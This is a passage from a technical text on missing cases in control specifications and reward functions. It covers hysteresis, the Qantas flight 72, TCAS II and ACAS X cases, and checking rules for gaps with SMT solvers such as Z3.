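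Hysteresis makes the action depend on earlier readings as well as the current one. At 40 metres the car may or may not be braking, depending on which threshold it crossed last, so a specification that gives one action for each distance no longer describes the car's behaviour. Hysteresis also delays switching. In the example, the reading has to fall a metre below the original threshold before the car starts to brake.

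Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, tested this trade-off with two learned policies, one that pursues goals and one that keeps the system safe. A network estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a safe state. The safety policy takes over when the estimate rises above one threshold and hands back control when it falls below another. On a cart that balances a pole, they compared three settings:

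| Safety policy takes over above | Hands back below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | no mistakes in any run, but few goals reached |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | more goals reached, but very many mistakes |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | best compromise |

Each setting had 12 training runs. With the best version of the method, the cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method that ignores safety. Unlike the cart, a simulated drone with 9 runs per setting was safest with equal thresholds, and hysteresis made it less stable. The right distance between thresholds therefore depends on the system as well as the noise.

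A switching region can also be too small. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), one policy swings a real pendulum upwards and another balances it. The initial switching rule was so strict that in one run the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the balancing policy would take over.

A margin moves the threshold to the safe side. Suppose the car must brake fully at 40 metres, its readings may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, and its transition band is 0.2 metres wide. It should then start braking at a reading of 40.7 metres. It will sometimes start at a true distance of 41.2 metres, which is earlier than necessary. Chattering still happens with a margin, but around a reading of 40.7 metres.

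Engineers can also reduce jitter by limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant, L. Lowering L from 5 to 1 per metre would widen the brake's transition band from 0.2 to at least 1 metre. Smoother policies often perform worse, but *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports stronger smoothing without losing performance on three benchmark tasks, and a smoother, more energy-efficient walk on a four-legged robot. However, if a car has to steer left or right around an obstacle, more smoothing would widen the range of starting points that lead into it.

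### Where the training data run out

Boundary cases that involve several conditions are often rare in training. Suppose a wet road, a failed sensor and a speed close to 30 each occur independently in 1% of steps. A training run of a million steps would contain about one step with all three. Even if the specification has a rule for this combination, one example will hardly affect the network.

The cart experiment offers some evidence that sparse data matter. With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake happened while the safety policy was already in control, so the switch had come too late. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues show a typical failure in which several networks trained to estimate the same quantity disagreed strongly just before the mistake. They conclude that the safety policy had too little training in those states. Another problem is that the number of steps back to safety jumps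 from finite to infinite once the cart can no longer recover. A continuous network can't represent this jump, so it tends to classify states as safe when the cart can't recover from them. The researchers added a second estimate, based on the distance to failure, to counteract this.

Beyond the range of its training data, the network must extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer networks with a common activation function, ReLU, soon become linear along any straight line from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that this result doesn't automatically extend to smoother activation functions. A single unit with one such function, GELU, flattens out on one side, but a whole GELU network diverged on both sides.

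A linear output that isn't flat eventually reaches an actuator limit. Suppose a brake policy has trained on speeds up to 40 and gives a command of 0.6 at 40. If its output rises by 0.05 per unit of speed above 40, the car brakes fully from 48 upwards. If it falls by 0.05 instead, the car stops braking at 52. Two networks can agree at every training speed and still differ in this way. A faulty speedometer that sends 9999 has the same effect as real driving at high speed.

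*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports policies that earn the same reward in training but perform differently in other conditions. The original policy follows a plume to its source in a constant wind, and the others come from changing its weights while keeping the training reward the same. When the wind turned by 45 degrees during a run, one of the altered policies found the source more than twice as often as the original. In noisy wind, and in a plume with a tenth of the usual density, the original always failed and the altered policy sometimes succeeded. The reward function still assigned values in these conditions, so the gap was in the training data rather than the specification. Completing a specification doesn't change how a policy behaves in such conditions unless the designer also trains on them.

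## Reported cases in aircraft and vehicle control

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an accident to Qantas flight 72, describes a widely held expert view that when software contributes to a serious accident, it has usually worked as designed and the flaw was in its requirements. In aerospace, the requirements are usually flawed because they are incomplete, especially about how systems interact. The bureau also noted that nobody had systematically measured how often such flaws contribute to incidents with flight control systems.

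The three cases below come from aviation. Engineers wrote the logic by hand for the Qantas aircraft's flight computers and for the collision avoidance system TCAS II. For TCAS II's successor, ACAS X, a computer calculated the advice to pilots by optimising a cost function. None of the three systems contains a trained network.

### Qantas flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

An Airbus A330's flight computers push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, gets high enough to risk a stall. Three sensors measure this angle, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. For most quantities, the computers use the middle of three readings, so one bad reading does little harm. That method doesn't suit the angle of attack because, when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which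 makes the middle reading wrong even though the left sensor is correct.

The hand-written logic therefore used the average of reading 1, from the left, and reading 2, from the right. It limited how fast this average could change and followed three further rules:

- If a reading differed from the middle one by more than a set amount for over 1 second, the computers rejected the data unit that sent it for the rest of the flight.
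- If reading 1 or 2 differed from the middle one by more than a set amount, even briefly, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the average of the current readings for one sample, without comparing them or limiting the change.

These rules handled almost every fault in a single reading:

| Fault in reading 1 | Response | Effect on the angle used |
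|---|---|---|
| jumps to a wrong value and stays there | hold; reject the unit after 1 second | none |
| drifts steadily away | the same, once it passes the limit | small and brief |
| one short spike | hold for 1.2 seconds, then return to normal | none |
| another spike that ends during the hold | ignore it | none |
| another spike that is present when the hold ends | accept it as valid | large |

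In the last row, each spike is shorter than 1 second, so the computers don't reject the unit. The computers sampled the readings every 40 milliseconds, so the hold lasted 30 samples. A wrong reading could have no effect during the hold, but the computers accepted it on the next sample.

On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its data units began to send spikes. The true angle of attack was about 2.3°, but the spikes in reading 1 reached 50.6°. The average, about 26°, activated two protections, which together moved the elevators 10° nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down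 followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

A larger spike, above 57.7°, would have caused a smaller movement. With a true angle of 2.3°, it would have raised the calculated angle above 30°, and the computers would then have changed to a simpler mode without one of the two protections. That would have left a command of at most 6°.

Redundant software didn't stop the error. Each computer had two channels, which different teams had programmed from the same specification, and both channels accepted the spike. They disagreed only because they sampled the readings at slightly different times. The system responded by passing control to another computer, but that computer used the same logic.

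After the accident, Airbus identified the sequence of two spikes and tested it in a simulator. The recorded elevator movement matched a simulation in which the second spike continued for about 400 milliseconds after the hold ended. The engineers needed at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce the second pitch-down.

#### Why nobody had found it

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold after a test flight in December 1991, when both right-hand readings were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. The redesigned logic held an old value for up to 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest acceptable time during manoeuvres. To prevent one hold from following another indefinitely, Airbus required the computers to take a new reading in between. The engineers hadn't considered that a spike might be present at that moment, and this reading let the spike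 through.

Their safety assessment did list the outcome, a pitch-down that the crew couldn't counteract. The only cause it identified was two data units sending wrong angles at the same time, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

Earlier flights had not revealed the danger either. The same data unit had sent spikes for 30 minutes on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Between 1992 and 2009, A330 and A340 aircraft flew over 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case in which spikes from one unit caused a pitch-down. That is about 3.6 events per 100 million hours, which the ATSB considers within the certification limit of 10 for an effect of this severity. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 20 per 100 million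 hours, so the true rate could have been above or below the limit.

The ATSB says the flaw appears to be an example of incomplete requirements, but doubts that this description is useful. Airbus already assumed that the logic could handle any fault in a single unit, so writing this down as a requirement wouldn't necessarily have led to more tests. A requirement about repeated spikes would have helped, but only someone who had already thought of them would have written it.

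A coverage check of the computer's rules, as described in section 1, would probably have passed too, because the rules did give an action for the end of the hold. The omission was in the requirements, which required acceptable behaviour if one reading ran away steadily but didn't cover repeated spikes. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. That would be a large task for a whole flight control system, but more reasonable for a change to a small part of it.

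Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any data unit that showed signs of the same fault. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software. The new version has further checks on whether the three readings agree, and it rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack oscillates. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found several more weaknesses in handling repeated spikes. None was significant, and they mattered only if another data unit was already unavailable.

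### TCAS II: no reversal within 100 feet

TCAS II is the standard collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, it gives the pilot an advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. Version 7.0 could reverse these advisories if the situation got worse.

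*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, describes the hand-written rules for reversing an advisory. A unit keeps its advisory as long as it calculates that the advisory will resolve the conflict, assuming its own pilot obeys. It normally allows only one reversal per encounter. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that version 7.0 also required a minimum vertical separation for a reversal, so it would not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

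Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude. TCAS tells pilot A to climb and pilot B to descend, but A follows an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft now descend at 1,500 feet per minute and remain at nearly the same altitude. A's unit keeps advising a climb because climbing would still work, and B's advice to descend would also work if A climbed. If B's unit reversed its advice and B climbed at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical separation would grow by 50 feet every second, but the 100-foot limitation prevents the reversal.

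The program's output for this case was to keep the current advisory. The designers had assumed that pilots obey advisories, so they overlooked the case in which one doesn't. In a study of recorded advisories around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high share moved in the wrong direction.

EUROCONTROL lists the flaw as a contributory factor in two accidents. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 came dangerously close near Yaizu, Japan, and people on board were injured. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen, Germany. Zeitlin and colleagues say a reversal might have avoided these outcomes, but the pilots would still have had to react in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) attributes the Überlingen collision to conflicting advice from TCAS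 and air traffic control. The two explanations are compatible, because conflicting advice can send two aircraft in the same direction and make a reversal necessary.

European analysts discovered the flaw by modelling in early 2000, before either accident, according to *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009). Monitoring then found real examples, and 12 incidents were known by the time of Zeitlin and colleagues' analysis: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan.

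To estimate the danger, analysts started from two incidents at one European airline in 14 months, or about 423,000 flight hours. That gives 4.7 incidents per million hours. They put the chance of a collision in such an incident at 0.46%, and Europe had about 12.5 million flight hours a year:

4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0046 × 12.5 million ≈ 0.27 collisions a year,

or about one every four years. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two incidents. Using the 95% confidence interval that Zeitlin and colleagues give for the incident rate, the result could be anything from one collision a year to one in 30 years. Even so, the central estimate exceeded the accepted safety limits.

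#### The repair and its limits

Version 7.1 makes two changes to fix this. Each unit now monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advisory, and if the aircraft is not, the unit calculates with the observed vertical speed instead of the advised one. The new version also relaxes the minimum vertical separation, so that a unit can reverse an advisory when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. In the example, B would then receive the advisory "climb, climb now".

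The usual measure of success is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. These are simulated results for encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS but one pilot ignores it:

| Model of air traffic | Version 7.0 | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| older US model | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European model | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| international (ICAO) model | 42.2% | 32.0% |
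| newer US model | 9.85% | 9.61% |

The last row comes from Espindle and colleagues, who tested all of version 7.1, including a new "level off" advisory. The other rows come from Zeitlin and colleagues, who tested only the reversal changes. The improvement is modest because most encounters don't depend on a reversal. In a model built from encounters like the known incidents, the repair reduced the probability of a near collision by 46%. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come just 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves little time to notice that a pilot isn't complying.

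The new rule can also cause a near collision that the old one would have avoided. If every pilot obeyed every advisory, version 7.0 would be slightly safer, though the risk would be tiny with either version. According to Zeitlin and colleagues, the repair becomes worthwhile once compliance falls below about 99%, and the monitoring results suggest that real compliance is far lower. European rules required version 7.1 on new large aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, more than 15 years after the first analysis.

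### ACAS X: advice from an optimised table

For ACAS X, engineers specified penalties and left the choice of advisories to an optimiser. A near mid-air collision has a large penalty, and each advisory has a small one because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them constantly. The optimiser uses a probabilistic model of how aircraft are likely to climb, descend or turn to calculate a score for every possible advisory in each of many situations. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the nearest situations, interpolates between them and chooses the advisory with the best score.

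The result is a policy, as in reinforcement learning, but stored as an explicit table instead of a network. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe a version made of two smaller tables, with about 700,000 and 38 million points. There are 16 advisories about vertical speed, plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

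The costs cover every outcome, so there is no gap like the one at v = 30. However, a low expected cost doesn't guarantee a safe advisory in every situation. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. An advisory then lowers the expected cost only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the reduction is smaller, the optimiser will choose no advisory, even if there is some risk.

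#### Which advisories are safe

Jeannin and colleagues wanted to know where the advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They first worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning all the positions from which a pilot who follows it will stay clear. For example, let an aircraft in level flight receive the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is u = 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once with an acceleration of a = g/4, or about 8 feet per second squared, the minimum height gained after t seconds is

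- y(t) = ½at² until the aircraft reaches u;
- y(t) = ut − u²/(2a) afterwards.

Another aircraft is r feet ahead and h feet higher, and the distance between them shrinks by c feet per second. The advisory is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − ct| > 500 or y(t) − h > 100.

If the other aircraft is at the same altitude, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 feet apart. A more cautious model allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, during which the aircraft may accelerate downwards at g/3. It then takes about 30 seconds to get 100 feet above the original altitude, and the required separation grows to about 24,000 feet.

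The researchers then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that no near collision can occur if the system issues each advisory only from within its safe region. In their model, the system can always keep its current advisory, so it never runs out of permitted actions, and keeping it is safe because each safe region is valid for an unlimited time. The proof uses a condition containing "for every time t", which is awkward to evaluate for millions of table entries, so the researchers also derived a formula without that phrase and proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same two formulas to show how the safety proof carries over from one to the other.

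Finally, they compared the safe regions with the table's advice. They proved that parts of the table were safe, but also found counterexamples in which following the advice could lead to a near collision. ACAS X was still in development and not yet on airliners, and the researchers passed the counterexamples to the development team.

A counterexample isn't necessarily a mistake in the table. "Do not climb" allows a level aircraft to stay level, so it doesn't alone prevent a collision with an aircraft at the same altitude. ACAS X might follow it with "descend" in time to avoid a collision, but the strict test ignores later advisories. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the method in 2016 to accept advisories that a later one can still correct. The extension was particularly useful for preventive advisories such as "do not climb", and it uncovered further unexpected behaviour in the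 table.

The guarantee assumes perfect measurements, an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed, and no turns by either aircraft. The comparison covers only the score table, not the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground.

#### Between the points of the table

The 2015 comparison starts with the table's grid points, but an aircraft is usually somewhere between them. Interpolation can produce an advisory there that neither neighbouring point recommends, as in this invented example:

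| Advisory | Score at point A | Score halfway | Score at point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| level off | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The best advisory is "climb" at A, "descend" at B, and "level off" halfway between them. Checking the advice only at A and B would leave "level off" untested, even if both results were safe.

A smaller boundary problem is that papers define a near mid-air collision differently. Zeitlin and colleagues count a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues prove a condition that requires more than 100 feet vertically or more than 500 feet horizontally, so a vertical separation of exactly 100 feet is too close if the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The difference matters because some aircraft report altitude in steps of 100 feet. Anyone counting near collisions from such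 reports would have to choose between the two definitions.

A flaw in the table is harder to repair than one in TCAS II's rules, because no single branch produces the bad advice. Developers can change the costs or the model and recalculate the table, but this may also change safe advice. They would then have to repeat the comparison, but the safe regions and their proofs would remain valid because they don't depend on the table.

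### From written rules to trained policies

Investigators of the Qantas accident could read the algorithm, identify the step that let the spike through and reproduce the elevator movement. Airbus could then remove that step. If a trained network had flown the aircraft, engineers could still have replayed the recorded readings and seen the same command, but they would have found no corresponding step in the network's weights.

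It would be harder still to show that a gap in the reward function had caused an accident. The reward function isn't stored on board the aircraft or vehicle, and the same behaviour could come from sparse training data or from the way the network interpolates. Engineers would have to fill the gap, retrain the policy and check whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also have to train several times with each version of the reward function, since two runs with the same one can produce different policies.

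The failure of the duplicate channels on flight 72 would apply only partly to learned control policies. Two networks trained with the same reward function share its defaults, just as the two channels shared a specification. But in situations that were rare in training, separately trained networks may produce different outputs, as they did just before some of the mistakes in the cart experiment in section 5. Engineers could use that difference as a warning, whereas the two channels on flight 72 differed only in timing in how they handled the spike.

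ACAS X is the closest of the three to a learned controller, because its behaviour also comes from optimising a number. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that their method could apply to systems based on machine learning, since the safe regions don't depend on how a system chooses its advice. But a network has no grid points to check one by one, so comparing its advice with the safe regions would need a different technique.

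None of these cases gives an estimate of how often a missing case in a reward function leads to an accident. Even for hand-written logic, the rate was still uncertain by a factor of about 200 after one event in 28 million flight hours on aircraft with the same angle-of-attack logic. Developers who retrain a learned controller every few months would have far less time to accumulate comparable experience with each version.

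## Checking a specification for missing cases

An engineer can search written rules for gaps before building or training a controller. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values of the variables in a logical formula with arithmetic make it true and, if so, returns an example. To find a gap, the engineer gives the solver a formula stating that an input satisfies none of the rules' conditions, called guards. Any example it returns is an input that no rule covers.

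### The procedure

1. Declare each input variable and its range, such as a speed v from 0 to 40.
2. Write down the guards of all the rules, G₁ to Gₙ.
3. Ask the solver for an input within the declared ranges that satisfies ¬G₁ ∧ ¬G₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Gₙ, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".
4. If there is no such input, the rules cover every declared case. If the solver returns one, decide what should happen there, change the rules and go back to step 3.

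For the two speed rules, the formula is 0 ≤ v ≤ 40 ∧ ¬(v < 30) ∧ ¬(v > 30), and its only solution is v = 30. If the designer changes the second guard to v ≥ 30, the formula has no solution. This proves that the rules cover every speed in the range, including the fractional speeds, which could never all be tested individually.

To find overlaps, the engineer uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies both guards in each pair of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs. The engineer needs to repeat the gap and overlap checks after each repair, because closing a gap can create an overlap. For example, changing both speed guards to include 30 would make both rules apply at that speed.

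A solver returns one input at a time, so it doesn't show how large a gap is. With the wet-road rule from section 1 added (+1 below 20), it might return a speed of 25 on a wet road. The three guards depend only on whether the road is wet and how the speed compares with 20 and 30, so every wet-road speed from 20 to just under 30 is also in the gap. The engineer can exclude that whole group and query the solver again. The fifth query has no solution, so the gap consists of four groups: exactly 30 on a dry road, and on a wet road 20 to just under 30, exactly 30, and above 30.

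Checking rules in pairs is enough to find any conflict when each rule requires one exact output. If rules allow a choice of outputs, three of them can conflict even though every pair is compatible. Suppose one rule allows gears 1 and 2, another allows 2 and 3, and a third allows 1 and 3. Each pair of rules has a gear in common, but no gear satisfies all three.

### The throttle table

The small car table of Menghi and colleagues, which section 1 used as an example, has three rules for the car's speed:

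| Rule | Applies when | New speed must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | throttle > 0 | previous speed + throttle |
| 2 | previous speed = 160 | below 160 |
| 3 | throttle < 0 | below the previous speed |

Negating the guards gives throttle ≤ 0, previous speed ≠ 160 and throttle ≥ 0. All three hold only when the throttle is zero and the previous speed is not 160, which is the gap from section 1.

A fourth rule that keeps the speed unchanged whenever the throttle is 0 would close the gap. But it would conflict with rule 2 when the previous speed is 160, because rule 2 requires a lower speed. The designer has to exclude 160 from the new rule or reconsider rule 2.

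The original three rules make three pairs:

| Rules | Both apply when | Required speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | throttle > 0, previous speed 160 | above 160 and below 160 | contradiction |
| 1 and 3 | never | – | no overlap |
| 2 and 3 | throttle < 0, previous speed 160 | below 160 in both | compatible |

A check that looked only at the guards would also report rules 2 and 3, which is a false alarm.

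The contradiction matters only if the car can reach exactly 160. It can, because rule 1 takes a car from 140 to 160 if the throttle is 20. If the throttle is still positive at the next step, no speed is permitted. If rule 1 instead required only that the speed increase, a car at 140 could go to 161 and never be at 160. The pair check would still report a contradiction at 160, but a controller could obey all the rules in every run that starts at another speed. Menghi and colleagues therefore define consistency over whole runs. A table is consistent if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs obeys the rules at every step.

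The first step of a run is its own boundary case because there is no previous speed. Their formal definition uses the current value as the "previous" value at that step, so Rule 1 would require the speed to equal itself plus a positive number, which is impossible. The tables in their experiments avoid this with a separate rule for start-up.

### Rules about duration

To check a rule about duration, the solver needs a separate throttle variable for each sample, because the rule depends on several readings. In the 0.4-second example from section 1, the required output is 1 above that duration and 2 below it. With a sample every 0.2 seconds, this run is a counterexample to coverage:

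| Time (s) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time above 3 so far (s) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Required output | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 1 |

With irregular samples, a run could go from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds between one sample and the next and miss the gap. The solver may choose the sample times as well as the throttle, so it can still find a run that includes 0.4 seconds.

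There are two ways to write such a question for a solver. A bounded encoding copies the rules once for each step, up to a fixed number of steps. Any gap the solver finds within that limit is real, but if it finds none, a longer run might still contain one. An unbounded encoding uses phrases such as "for every step" and covers runs of any length, but the solver may return "unknown".

### What a solver could confirm

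No program can decide for every table whether it has a gap. Menghi and colleagues prove this with a table whose only rule is "if A ≠ 0, the output is 0", where A is a polynomial in whole-number variables. The table has a gap exactly when A = 0 has a solution, and mathematicians have shown that no method can decide this for every polynomial. Even a short rule can have a gap that tests are unlikely to reach. For example, a rule that applies to positive whole numbers x and y whenever x² ≠ 61y² + 1 has its first gap at x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

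The proof involves only multiplication of whole numbers, not time or previous values. Most control rules compare a measurement with a constant. When rules are linear and depend only on the current step, a solver can always determine whether they cover every case.

To test harder rules, with previous values and a choice of outputs, Menghi and colleagues built a tool called Theano on top of the solver Z3. They could find no public collection of such tables, so they wrote four short ones, covering each combination of complete or incomplete with consistent or contradictory. Each contains a numerical threshold, and 40 values from 50 to 2,000 turned the four designs into 160 tables. They ran every table ten times with each of eight encodings, 12,800 runs in all, with a limit of two hours. These are the shares of runs that ended with a definite answer:

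| True state of the table | Unbounded encodings | Bounded encodings |
|---|---|---|
| has a gap | 0% | 98.25–100% |
| has no gap | 99.75–100% | 99.5–100% |
| contains a contradiction | 0% | 98.25–99.75% |
| is consistent | 0% | 0% |

Coverage checks with the unbounded encodings took less than a second to confirm that a table was complete, and no successful bounded coverage check took longer than 17 seconds. Finding contradictions took up to about two and a half minutes.

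Confirming that a table is consistent was much harder than finding a gap, which takes only one run in which no guard holds. A table is contradictory if, for some input sequence, every possible output sequence breaks a rule, so the solver must show that every input sequence has a permitted response. With the threshold lowered to 10, the tool confirmed one of the two consistent designs in every run and the other in 82.5% of runs, but some runs took 100 minutes. At a threshold of 50, it confirmed them in 15% and 0% of runs.

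The bounded results depend on a favourable choice of step limit. The researchers knew that a counter in the contradictory tables would cause a contradiction when it reached the threshold, so they set the limit to the threshold plus one. An engineer who limits the search to 100 steps would miss a contradiction that first occurs after 1,000. The gap in one of the incomplete designs, by contrast, can occur as early as the second step. The variety among the 160 tables is also limited, because each table differs from 39 others only in one constant.

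### The A-7 requirements after two reviews

An older experiment provides better evidence about real documents. Heitmeyer and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the revised requirements for the A-7 aircraft's flight program, which has more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. Two teams had carefully reviewed the document before its publication, one of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including a co-author of the paper, and one of engineers who maintained the program.

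In the first experiment, the tool checked 36 condition tables with 98 rows for both gaps and overlaps. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real. The other two concerned combined settings of two input devices, and the researchers confirmed by hand that those rows were correct. All 17 real errors, spread over 11 tables, were missing cases:

| What was missing | Errors |
|---|---|
| the third value of a variable called Slewing | 9 |
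| some of the submodes of a test called GRTest | 4 |
| a steering phase, after a revision replaced three phases with four | 3 |
| some inputs outside two conditions about range | 1 |

Only the last error involved a measured quantity. The other 16 came from tables that left out an item from a list, so a search confined to numerical thresholds would have missed nearly all of the errors. The check also has to be repeated after every revision, because the tables behind the steering errors may have been complete when they were written and become incomplete when the list grew.

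According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the reviewers had overlooked gaps in particular because spotting a gap requires knowing every value a variable can take, while an overlap is visible from the conditions in the table alone. A row with conditions for two values looks finished unless the reader remembers that there is a third. In the A-7 document, the lists of values were outside the tables, and several were missing. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the paper doesn't report how many errors of each kind the reviewers had already found and corrected.

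Reviewers also miss overlaps when a table is long enough. The second experiment covered three tables that describe how the program changes from one mode to another, with 48 modes and 700 rows. One table fills more than 14 pages. The checker compared 4,319 pairs of rows and found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the weapons table. A few are probably harmless because the events can't occur, but many were already in the prose documents the requirements came from.

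One overlap can occur when the aircraft is in the Inertial navigation mode at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and its Doppler radar becomes available. If three further conditions hold, two rows that each look reasonable by themselves send the program to different modes, one to Airborne Alignment and the other to Doppler Inertial.

The researchers checked these three tables only for overlaps. An unlisted event leaves the mode unchanged under the convention from section 1, so a coverage check would find no missing cases. It could not distinguish a forgotten transition from one left out deliberately. Reward machines that use self-loops for missing transitions have the same weakness.

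The checker also misses conflicts between events with a common cause. Heitmeyer and Labaw (1993), in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications*, explain that one event may trigger two others, each requiring a different mode. Comparing the two conditions alone doesn't reveal that they occur together. The number of errors found also depends on when the tool stops searching. An early version reported only one overlap for each pair of combined conditions, so it found fewer than 57 errors.

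The checks took 245 seconds in total on a 1990s workstation. They were fast because the tables divide the problem by mode, so the tool could examine each row separately instead of exploring every state the aircraft can reach. By contrast, reviewers of the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada did such checks by hand, in documents that weighed 40 kilograms. The whole certification, of which these checks were only part, cost more than $40 million.

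Heimdahl and Leveson had similar results with the requirements for TCAS II. Their tool checked whether the specification gave a response to every possible input event, and whether any event could lead to two different states. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, it covered large portions of the requirements and detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed. It could not be expected to find every dangerous omission. In the reversal flaw from section 6, for example, the rules did give an output, so no response was missing.

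### Checking the branches of a reward function

The same procedure works for a reward function. This program checks the three rules for dry and wet roads with Z3:

```
from z3 import *
v, wet = Real("v"), Bool("wet")
guards = [And(Not(wet), v < 30),   # reward +1
          And(Not(wet), v > 30),   # reward -1
          And(wet, v < 20)]        # reward +1
s = Solver()
s.add(v >= 0, v <= 40)             # declared range
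s.add(Not(Or(guards)))             # no rule applies
print(s.check())
```

It prints `sat`, which means that the formula has a solution, and `s.model()` then gives an input from the gap.

The list contains only guards that the designer wrote on purpose. If the reward code ends in an `else` or starts the reward at zero, every input gets a value, and a check that included these defaults would never report a gap. The programmer has to leave them out, look at the inputs the solver returns, and decide for each whether the default is what the designer wants.

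A reward function is in most respects easier to check than the tables in the Theano experiments. It assigns an exact number, so there is no choice of outputs, and two rules conflict only if both guards can hold at once while their numbers differ. Most reward functions also depend only on the current step and the next state. Earlier values matter when a designer rewards something like staying in a lane for three seconds.

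Many rewards are sums of several terms, such as one for speed and one for comfort. The guards of different terms are supposed to overlap, so comparing them would produce many false alarms. Each term therefore needs its own check, as if it were a separate table.

#### Declared ranges

The solver can find gaps only within the declared range. If the car reaches 42 on a downhill road, a check from 0 to 40 doesn't cover the reward it gets. A range that is too wide is less harmful, since it makes the solver report cases that can't occur, as it did for the two input devices in the A-7 tables. An engineer can exclude these cases by adding an assumption about the system, but a wrong assumption would hide a real gap.

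The variable `v` in the program is a real number, so it can't represent a missing reading from a failed sensor. Solvers can also calculate with floating-point numbers, which include NaN for a missing reading. But the declaration "v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 40" would exclude NaN, because both comparisons are false for NaN. If the programmer instead declares that v is not below 0 and not above 40, NaN remains a possible input. The solver then finds that even the guards v < 30 and v ≥ 30 leave a gap.

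#### Readable guards

The guards must also be in a form the solver can handle. Comparisons of speeds and distances are easy, but the solver may return "unknown" for guards that contain functions such as sines and exponentials. If a reward depends on whether a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image, an engineer can treat the network's output as a true-or-false variable. The check then covers what the reward function does in both cases, but not whether the network's output is correct.

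This simplification can cause false alarms when two guards depend on the same measurement. Section 4 described event code that reports "near" below 2 centimetres and "far" above 2 centimetres. If the solver treats "near" and "far" as unrelated variables, it reports that both could be false and that both could be true, although they can't both be true. If it is given the actual comparisons with the distance d, it reports only d = 2. Checking a reward machine for missing transitions takes only one query per state, so two queries would cover all 512 cases of the office task.

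### Rules that permit too much

Coverage requires only that some rule applies to each input, even if that rule barely restricts the output. In the throttle table, when a car is at 100 with a slightly negative throttle, rule 3 allows a new speed of 99, but also 0. Menghi and colleagues call such requirements flexible, and engineers often write them deliberately to leave room for different designs.

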